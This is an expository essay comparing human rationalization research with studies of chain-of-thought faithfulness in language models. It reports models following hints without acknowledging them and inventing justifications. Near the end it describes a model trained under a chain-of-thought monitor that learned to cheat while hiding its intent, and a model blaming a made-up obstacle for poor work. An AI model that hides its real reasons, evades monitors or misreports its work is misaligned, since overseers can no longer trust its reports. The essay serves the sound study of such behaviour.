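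Nisbett and Wilson had not tested reports of the first kind. They accepted that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them during a decision or told them in advance to watch their thoughts. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to sceptical readings of the stocking study, arguing that they are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

The shopper's explanation still doesn't answer the contrastive question of why they chose that pair rather than an identical one. A fine knit may explain why they liked the pair, but the other pairs had the same knit. The impression that the knit was finer might explain the choice, and the pair's position may have caused that impression. In that case "it seemed finer" would be true but incomplete, as "I was thirsty" is when given as the reason for choosing the orange juice.

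### Split-brain patients

The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux could identify what caused a single action by one person. They studied people whose severe epilepsy surgeons had treated by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, so the patient usually cannot say what the picture was.

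In a test described in 1978, researchers showed a snow scene to the right hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere. He then chose matching pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When the researchers asked him why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, they flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when asked where he was going, said he was getting a Coke.

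P.S.'s explanation for choosing the shovel is a rationalization in the sense used here. The left hemisphere could see that the left hand had chosen the shovel, but not the snow that had led to the choice, and it produced a reason that connected the shovel to the claw. P.S. gave this reason without any sign of guessing.

But the surgeon had removed the connection that would normally have carried the missing information. These cases show what people can say when they have no access to the real cause, but not how often everyone else lacks that access. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) adds that patients' invented explanations are often easy to recognize because they are so disconnected from reality, while an ordinary person's might be perfectly reasonable. Researchers therefore need a way to get healthy people to give explanations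 that the researchers know are false, so that they can compare these with ordinary explanations.

### Explaining a choice that someone else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the other photograph instead.

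Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, revealed the trick and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs that might have been switched. Even with these later reports included, participants had detected at most 26% of the swaps. Giving them unlimited time to choose improved detection somewhat, but using less similar faces did not. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. When they described such an experiment to people who had noticed nothing, 84% were confident they would have spotted the swap.

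In the notation used earlier, the experimenter replaces the action a with a different action, a′, and checks which one the explanation fits. Some people justified the new photograph by citing a feature that only the woman in it had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. That feature cannot have been the reason for their choice, so this experiment, unlike the stocking study, shows that a particular person's explanation was false.

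Other explanations fit the face the person had originally chosen. One person said she had chosen a woman for her smile, while holding a photograph of the other woman, who looked solemn. Many more explanations mentioned something both women had, such as a nice nose, so nobody could tell which face was being described.

Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found no difference between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices in emotion, detail or certainty. People questioned their own motives more often when explaining swapped choices, but did so in only 5% of those explanations. For the 2006 paper, the group looked much harder for differences. In a new study, 80 people had four seconds for each choice and detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing detected swaps and unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of unswapped choices and 163 of swapped ones.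 Half the participants gave their reasons in about 20 words on average, and the experimenter encouraged the other half to talk for up to a minute.

The researchers compared the transcripts on more than 30 measures, including hesitations, laughter, vocabulary and word patterns associated with lying. They found two differences, both only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about unswapped choices and 7.8% of those about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. One or two such differences would be expected by chance with so many measures. Neither remained significant after correction for the number of measures, and neither appeared in the 2005 data. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men and women, which shows that they could detect differences in the transcripts.

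In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London took the similarity to imply that people may explain their real choices by the same process they use to explain choices they never made. The 2005 paper had raised the stronger possibility that invented explanations are the norm and truthful ones need special evidence.

That possibility remains open, but the similarity between the transcripts gives it little support. Someone could give "she has beautiful eyes" as a true reason or an invented one, so comparing the wording will not distinguish them. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. They think it strained to suppose that people were describing their original reasons on both kinds of trial, because many explanations fitted the swapped-in face so well.

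Choosing between strangers' faces is also a minor decision, and people may know more about choices that matter to them. The same researchers later tested choices that were more familiar, though not much more important. They had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly swapped the samples. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

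### What people know about their choices

Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) examined how much people's reports of their decisions reflect the original decision. They used a brain–computer interface to track decisions from brain activity, then sometimes gave people false feedback about what they had decided. The reports reflected both the internal evidence and the feedback, but the feedback had more influence when people accepted a decision that was not theirs. People did this most often when the internal evidence was weak, and they were more confident in these false reports than in their accurate ones.

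This fits the mixture of explanations in the card trick better than the view that people always invent reasons or always report reasons they already had. The photograph in someone's hand is normally excellent evidence of what they chose a few seconds earlier, so it is reasonable to rely on it. Doing so leads to a mistake only because an experimenter has tampered with the photograph. The confidence result is more worrying, because listeners tend to treat confidence as a sign of truth.

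The psychologist Adam Morris and colleagues tested self-knowledge without deceiving anyone. They asked people to choose repeatedly between options with several features, then to say how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the choices. A common way to estimate them extends the noisily rational model to several features:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(w₁ · d₁ + w₂ · d₂ + …)

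Here d₁ is the difference between options A and B in the first feature, and w₁ is how much the person cares about that feature. Suppose adding a spoonful of sugar to a drink doubles the odds that a customer picks it, and raising its price by a euro cuts them to a quarter. The weights are then the natural logarithms of 2 and ¼, about 0.69 and −1.39, so a customer who says that a euro matters twice as much as a spoonful of sugar is right.

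Morris and colleagues found that people's reports were quite accurate, and researchers have since made the same comparison with language models. The result does not contradict the stocking study, because people would expect the features in these choices to matter and were likely to attend to them. The method also avoids Smith and Miller's objection, because it estimates each person's weights from many of their own choices.

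Accurate weights describe how strongly each feature affected the choices on average, but not how the person combined the features, since different ways of combining them could produce nearly the same weights. People could also learn their own weights by noticing which drinks they keep ordering, without any insight into how they made each decision. An observer who had watched the same orders could learn the weights that way too, which is why Nisbett and Wilson's standard is useful here.

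### When an invented reason becomes a real one

Suppose a café customer asks for apple juice, gets orange juice by mistake and, when asked about the order, says "I like orange juice". This is a false explanation of the order. But if the customer comes to believe it and asks for orange juice the next day, it correctly explains the second order. An observer who tested the explanation by using it to predict the second order would predict correctly, even though the explanation was false when the customer first gave it.

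*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) reviews evidence that people change their preferences to fit choices they think they have made. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more, and people who thought they had chosen Thailand showed the opposite change. When people really choose something and later rate it more highly, the choice may only have revealed a slight preference they already had. That can't explain this result, because the participants hadn't chosen anything.

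Believing that one made a choice may be enough to produce this change, without any invented reason. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) more directly separated the effect of this belief from that of inventing reasons. They secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions, then asked one group to confirm the altered answers and another to defend them as well. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Both groups' opinions moved towards the altered answers, and the change was still measurable a week later, but it was considerably larger in the group that had defended them. Inventing reasons therefore seems to have had an effect of its own.

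Cushman argues that the mind adopts false accounts of its own actions because doing so can produce useful beliefs. Instinct, habit and social norms also guide behaviour, and they often contain useful information that conscious reasoning lacks. For example, an infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then explains the action to itself as avoiding danger, it acquires a belief that is true and useful in other situations, even though that belief did not cause the action.

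Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, but the infant has no hidden goal to discover. The process constructs a goal, and Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction".

He accepts that rationalization can go wrong. Someone who wants cookies from the kitchen but wanders into the living room would gain nothing by deciding that they never wanted cookies. The benefit depends on how often the causes people overlook were good guides. A shopper who picks the right-most stockings and concludes that they have a finer knit forms a false belief about them.

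Some critics replied that rationalization is unlikely to help in many important situations, or that it mainly helps by making people more predictable to those they cooperate with. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the strength of the evidence for it. None of these positions implies that an invented reason correctly explains the original action. On Cushman's theory, the reason is false about the past even when it improves later decisions.

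### A stated reason and the record of a decision

Judges cannot rerun a government decision with one cause removed, but they can sometimes read what officials wrote while making it, as they did in the US Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people about their citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting.

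The Court held, by five votes to four, that adding the question was reasonable given the evidence before Ross, and that he had reasonably explained his choice. A different five-to-four majority then found that his explanation did not match how he had reached the decision. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only justice in both majorities.

The parties had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the official record. This material showed that Ross began taking steps to add the question about a week after taking office, and it gave no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting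 Rights Act. He then asked staff whether the question could be added without a request.

The Justice Department's civil rights division expressed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Its letter asking for the data drew heavily on contributions from Ross's department. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to provide the data, the Justice Department declined. This refusal is similar to the test of whether Mary eats asparagus for her health. A department that wanted better data should have been interested in other ways to get it, but one that was helping Ross add the question had no reason to consider them.

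The Court did not object that Ross had wanted the question before he had a legal justification for it. Officials often arrive with preferences and ask their staff to find support for them, and judges may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. But the Court concluded that the only reason stated here "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the department. The record was enough to reject that reason, but the Court did not say what the real one was. The lower court had likewise found only that the real reasons were unknown and had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act.

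Justice Clarence Thomas, in a partial dissent that two other justices joined, thought the evidence was too thin to support even this conclusion. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of hiding their motives. The order of events is also limited evidence, because a reason that officials found late cannot have started the process but could still have influenced whether they went through with the decision. The majority's case is stronger because it also relied on how the officials searched for a reason and on the Justice Department's apparent lack of interest in the data.

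## Experiments that change a model's prompt or its written reasoning

Researchers can edit a language model's prompt or its chain of thought and compare the answers. This is close to rerunning the census decision without Ross's original motive to see whether he would still have added the question, which nobody could do.

### Hints that point to a wrong answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment on language models similar to Nisbett and Wilson's on shoppers. They biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example by adding a suggestion from a supposed expert. The biasing features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early version of the test on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. When a hint had changed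 the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. For each question, Young picked a wrong option at random, then asked the question again with each of six hints favouring that option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. The five hints that added text to the prompt were influential in 10,276 runs, about a third of their runs. The sixth, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, rarely worked. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

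| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with almost no relation to their size. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 results, which were much lower. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier score, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed since.

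The counting method also makes a large difference. Young tried a second method that first searched the chains for telltale words, such as "professor", and accepted any match as an acknowledgement. By that count, models acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time instead of 53.9%. A match shows that the model noticed the hint, but the judge looked for chains that depended on it. A chain can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds.

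A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for hint-related words. Across 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong option, 55.4% had these words only in the chain of thought, 32.4% had them in both texts and 11.8% had them in neither. In 819 such cases, GPT-OSS-120B's final answers never contained any of them. Anyone who reads only the final answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. The keyword lists are crude, however. They include "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which a model might use in discussing the question itself, and they miss paraphrases such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable".

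### Why silence about a hint proves less than it seems

Suppose a model faces the same hard question many times and picks A in 50% of runs, B in 30%, and C and D in 10% each. A researcher asks once, gets A, and then adds a hint for B. The model now picks B in 60% of runs. The researcher will attribute every B answer to the hint, but the model would have picked B in 30% of runs without it. If the hint never makes the model switch away from B, half of the B answers would have been B without the hint. A chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the hint may be a fair account of those answers. Smith and Miller made the same objection to the detergent study, where about half the people who said "Tide" would have said it anyway.

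Young asked each unhinted question only once, so the problem applies there too. It is probably small, because models that answer roughly 70% to 90% of the questions correctly will rarely choose a particular wrong option by chance.

The problem is larger when the hint is correct. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second attempt. In a 2026 replication on thirty models, Claude Opus 4.1 corrected itself about 31% of the time without any hint. All thirty models followed some wrong hints and acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. When the researchers dropped the questions that a model sometimes solved unaided, the gap shrank to 19 points. Some of the answers that didn't acknowledge a correct hint may therefore not have depended on it.

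Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without seeing the hint. They gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer, along with a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Without the hint, it gave the same verdict 37% of the time, so nearly two in five of the agreeing answers may not have needed it. Repeating the question shows how common such answers are but doesn't identify them individually. Some researchers try to do that with probes.

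In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, even if the hint changed the answer, just as "I was thirsty" is an incomplete reason for ordering orange juice. A model's internal computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account of it in a few sentences has to omit most of them.

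This distinction is reasonable, but an omission can be serious. If the hint was the model's only reason for choosing B over A, a chain of thought that discusses the merits of B but not the hint doesn't explain that choice.

To test whether models fail to mention hints for lack of space, Zaman and Srivastava had three small open models answer each question many times. They calculated the chance that at least one of 16 answers that followed the hint would mention it. For a hint from a professor, this chance reached nearly 90% with Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% with the other two models. For two hints in the prompt's formatting, it barely rose with more attempts. They conclude that many of the answers that didn't mention the professor were merely incomplete.

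That conclusion does not follow. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its answers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The figure would rise this way regardless of why the other 87% of answers didn't mention the hint. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that the answers that leave it out are faithful.

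Another of their experiments tells us more, because it separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act on the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Write p(prompt, chain) for the probability of the hinted answer when the model is given a certain prompt and a certain chain of thought. The two effects are

direct = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

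indirect = p(original prompt, hinted chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

A "hinted chain" is the chain that a model wrote after seeing the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used only hinted chains that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, these chains made the hinted answer more likely for all three models, even after the researchers had removed the hint from the prompt. The hint had evidently led the models to write arguments for the hinted answer, and those arguments then influenced the models' answers even without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava later extended their comparison of faithfulness tests to reasoning models.

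They take the indirect effect as evidence that such chains are not purely post-hoc. But a chain can influence the answer and still be a rationalization. When a model works backwards from a hinted answer of 4 and writes a derivation that ends in 4, the derivation makes the model more likely to answer 4. A false explanation can thus help cause what happens next, as it did for the people in Strandberg's experiment who defended altered political answers.

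### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Hints are artificial, and a model might respond to a prompt with a planted answer key differently from an ordinary question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false explanations without planting hints. They asked models questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y larger than X?" After removing pairs where the same answer could be right for both questions, such as when the two items are equal in size, they had 4,834 pairs on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places.

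In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

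Some contradictions are just mistakes, since a model that doesn't know when a film came out will sometimes guess wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. Across all questions of that type, its answers had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And this lean had to favor the wrong answer on the version where the model did worse.

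GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate among the 15 models, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking allowance had 0.04%, or two pairs. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much longer allowance raised its rate slightly. With the longer allowance, it invented reasons for its answers to some questions that it had earlier declined for lack of information.

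The lowest rates are hard to interpret, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their data is still ambiguous after filtering. Earlier versions of the filter produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

Some of the contradictions may arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. If the model recalls a film's release year as 1994 under one wording and 1997 under the other, it could give contradictory answers even though each chain of thought faithfully describes the reasoning behind its answer.

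For a typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts without any change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model selected facts to suit its answer even here, because the facts changed in the direction that supported it. But wording could also bias recall in a consistent direction, so this evidence is not decisive. Better evidence comes from the 18% of pairs in which the model used the same facts but changed its argument, as with the river and the salt flat, because faulty recall cannot explain that change. Arcuschin and colleagues also report signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning starts.

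A contradiction shows that no single stable rule produced both answers, but not which explanation is false. The model may have compared hemispheres when it answered the first question about the river, and made up a reason only for the second.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found false claims in chains of thought that led to correct answers. One competition problem was to find the exponents n for which a certain equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n of 2 or more. The chain contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified this step as an obviously invalid deduction. A careful reader could still tell from the chain that the model had no proof.

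### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Researchers can also change a model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests, cut off its reasoning after each sentence, and asked for an answer. On three science tests, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a test of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Without a chain of thought, the model answered 82% to 96% of the science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

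The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model used the wrong figure and got 6%. Because 6% was not one of the options, it chose 4.67%. The correct number was still in the question, so the model was clearly using the written step.

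Two further tests checked whether the text helped for reasons other than its content. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the model was not just benefiting from extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning did little harm, so the benefit did not depend on a code hidden in the choice of words.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three properties that such experiments can test. In the notation used here, with c for the context, r for the reasoning trace and a for the answer, they are:

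- *Sufficiency*: the trace determines the answer, so the uncertainty H(a | r) is low.
- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the context adds almost no information about the answer, so I(c; a | r) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

The *conditional mutual information* I(c; a | r) is how much learning c reduces uncertainty about a for someone who already knows r. Reconstruction tests measure something close to sufficiency. Jia and colleagues want all three properties together, because a trace can have one without the others. For example, a trace may contain everything needed to reach the answer even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

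A chain can be sufficient and complete by these definitions without mentioning what led the model to its answer. Suppose a hint leads the model to B, and the chain never mentions the hint but ends with "so the answer is B". If the model always repeats its own conclusion, nothing in the prompt can add information about the answer beyond what the chain gives, so the chain meets both definitions. They measure how information gets from the prompt to the answer and don't test whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to it.

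Necessity is hard to measure well. One method is to block the model's access to its chain of thought and see how much the probabilities of its answers shift. Another is to calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token. With g_t for the sensitivity to token t, the share that belongs to the reasoning is

(sum of g_t over the tokens of r) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen's reasoning to score higher on necessity. It scored higher on the sensitivity measure but lower on the blocking measure, and they concluded that the blocking measure is unreliable on its own. The check is weak because it involved only two models and used acknowledgement of the hint as the standard of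 faithfulness, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava reject.

### The role of difficulty

Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that models rely on written reasoning when they cannot do the task without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026; a different Jia) tested this more directly. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning it.

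| Test | Accuracy without errors | Followed the error | Corrected it openly | Passed over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

Errors carried through to the answer more often on harder tests. This table alone doesn't show that difficulty was responsible, because the maths errors were altered numbers and the others were false statements. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in a much harder set of arithmetic problems, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time. False statements in the grade-school problems misled it only 6.5% of the time. The rate also varied widely within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of error were the same throughout. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology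 and 53.7% in the global facts category.

Human annotators thought the scoring had overstated the effect on the hardest test. In a random sample, they found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases on that test, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on the grade-school maths, so the trend remains but is less steep.

A Llama model showed the same pattern. A distilled DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed far fewer errors, at most 16.8% on any of the three tests. Its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. None of the three models had more than 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how far the pattern holds for the much larger models in general use.

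Du and colleagues found a similar trend without inserting any errors. They restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in this probability when the step is added:

importance = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

Many responses to easy maths problems contained no step that mattered by this measure, while almost every response to hard competition problems had at least one. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the probability. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of a point, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences read like ordinary self-checking. Other language models that read such responses were poor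 at identifying the steps that mattered, especially when the final answer was correct.

Du and colleagues also applied this measure to the accounts of personal conflicts. At least one step was important in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it, so the hint had usually determined the verdict before the model wrote any reasoning.

However, a step can score zero even if the answer depends on it. If a model would carry out the same sub-calculation in every run, writing it down doesn't change any probabilities.

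### Is the model ignoring the error or correcting it?

A model that reaches the right answer despite an error planted in its written reasoning may have noticed the error. Someone who finds "2 + 2 = 5" in their own notes and writes 4 on the next line is still using the notes. So when a model does not follow a false step, we can't conclude that it would also have ignored a true one.

Jia and Mu try to meet this objection by separating cases where the model openly corrects the error from cases where it passes over the error without comment. They had a language model sort the continuations that had not followed the error, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. Across four versions, the share sorted as passing over the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators working independently agreed with each other on 97.4% of 500 cases, and they found fewer open corrections than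 the original labels contained.

A correction need not appear in the text. The model may detect that a number conflicts with the question and recompute it without mentioning the conflict. The 94.5% of grade-school errors that Gemma passed over could include many such cases. Errors that the model follows are easier to interpret because they show that the text affected the answer.

Cutting the reasoning short avoids the objection because it leaves no error to correct. It shows whether the model needed to write the remaining steps, but not whether those steps describe how it reached its answer. A model might solve an easy sum internally by the same method it then writes out. Deleting the text would not change the answer, even though the text was accurate. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out.

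Some evidence suggests that unneeded reasoning and false reasoning tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a chain of thought mostly when the model already had a strong belief about the question, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when its belief was weak. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step and the answer depend on earlier text other than the steps that logically support them. For answers, this dependence went with greater uncertainty but was only weakly and inconsistently related to correctness. If these results hold up, a test that treats every unneeded chain as unfaithful will flag the wrong ones, and a correct answer is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

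### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

People who monitor AI models may not need a full account of how a model reached its answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published by METR, which evaluates AI models, in August 2025, argues that perfect faithfulness is a very high bar and that most safety work may not require it. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a tool, like a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, and less as the model's account of itself. A chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still show what the model was working on.

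METR (2025) tested this with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to tell that the model was using a clue. This fits the results on difficulty. A hint such as "the professor thinks it's B" takes no work to follow, so a model can use it and write about something else. A model has to work out a complicated clue, and some of that work then appears in the text. The low acknowledgement rates in some hint experiments may therefore be a poor guide to whether a monitor would notice a complicated plan.

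This finding is weaker than a finding of faithfulness, because the monitor could detect that the model had used a clue even if the chain of thought was wrong about how or why. The argument also depends on the model having no incentive to leave its reasoning out of the text, and training can create one.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to cheat without revealing that intention. Anyone who judged the model by its chain of thought alone would have believed it was behaving better than it was.

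A model might also do poor work and blame an obstacle it made up. Unlike an unmentioned hint, a made-up obstacle is a claim that someone can check. But showing that the obstacle never existed would not reveal why the work was poor, much as the Supreme Court could reject Ross's stated reason without identifying the real one.

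## Measurements inside a model before and during its explanation

If researchers can predict a model's eventual answer from its activations before it writes any explanation, the reasoning it then writes may not have produced that answer. Researchers can also change the activations to test whether the information they found affects what the model does.

### How probes and steering work

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions and writes out its reasoning each time. Researchers record its activation x at the last token of each prompt, before the reasoning starts, and then wait for the answers. One simple kind of probe is the difference between two averages:

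w = (average x before a "yes") − (average x before a "no")

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The researchers predict the answer to a new question by calculating the cosine of the angle between the question's activation and w. A higher cosine indicates "yes".

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), then w is (2, −1). A new activation of (4, 1) has a cosine of 0.76 with w, so the probe predicts "yes". An activation of (1, 4) has a cosine of −0.22, so it predicts "no".

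Researchers usually report a probe's performance as *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

x → x + αw

With α = 2, the activation (1, 4) becomes (5, 2), and its cosine with w rises to 0.66. If the model now answers "yes" where it would have answered "no", then moving the activation along w can change the answer, which the probe alone could not have shown.

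### Reading an answer before the reasoning

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied both techniques to five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered four kinds of two-option question, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence. The probe read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". In a separate test, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either dots or an altered version that supported the wrong answer. The ranges cover the five models.

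| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answer changed with dots | Answer changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out more of the answer in the text on that task. The pattern holds less well for individual models. Writing out the reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain of all, yet its answers were the easiest of the five models' to predict in advance.

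Cox and colleagues call an answer "pre-committed" if the model settles on it before reasoning. The anachronism results suggest that this term is too strong, and that the models already favored one answer heavily but the reasoning could still change it. The probe predicted the anachronism answers almost perfectly, but wrong reasoning still changed more than half of them.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers, but pushing hard in a random direction also flipped up to about half. With two options, a model too disrupted to reason will guess. The probe's direction was still more effective than random ones in every comparison, and the gap was widest for the two largest models, which random pushes disturbed less.

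The steered models justified their wrong answers in two main ways. Some invented a premise. One model was told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. It wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. Others stated the facts correctly and then contradicted them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and that papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

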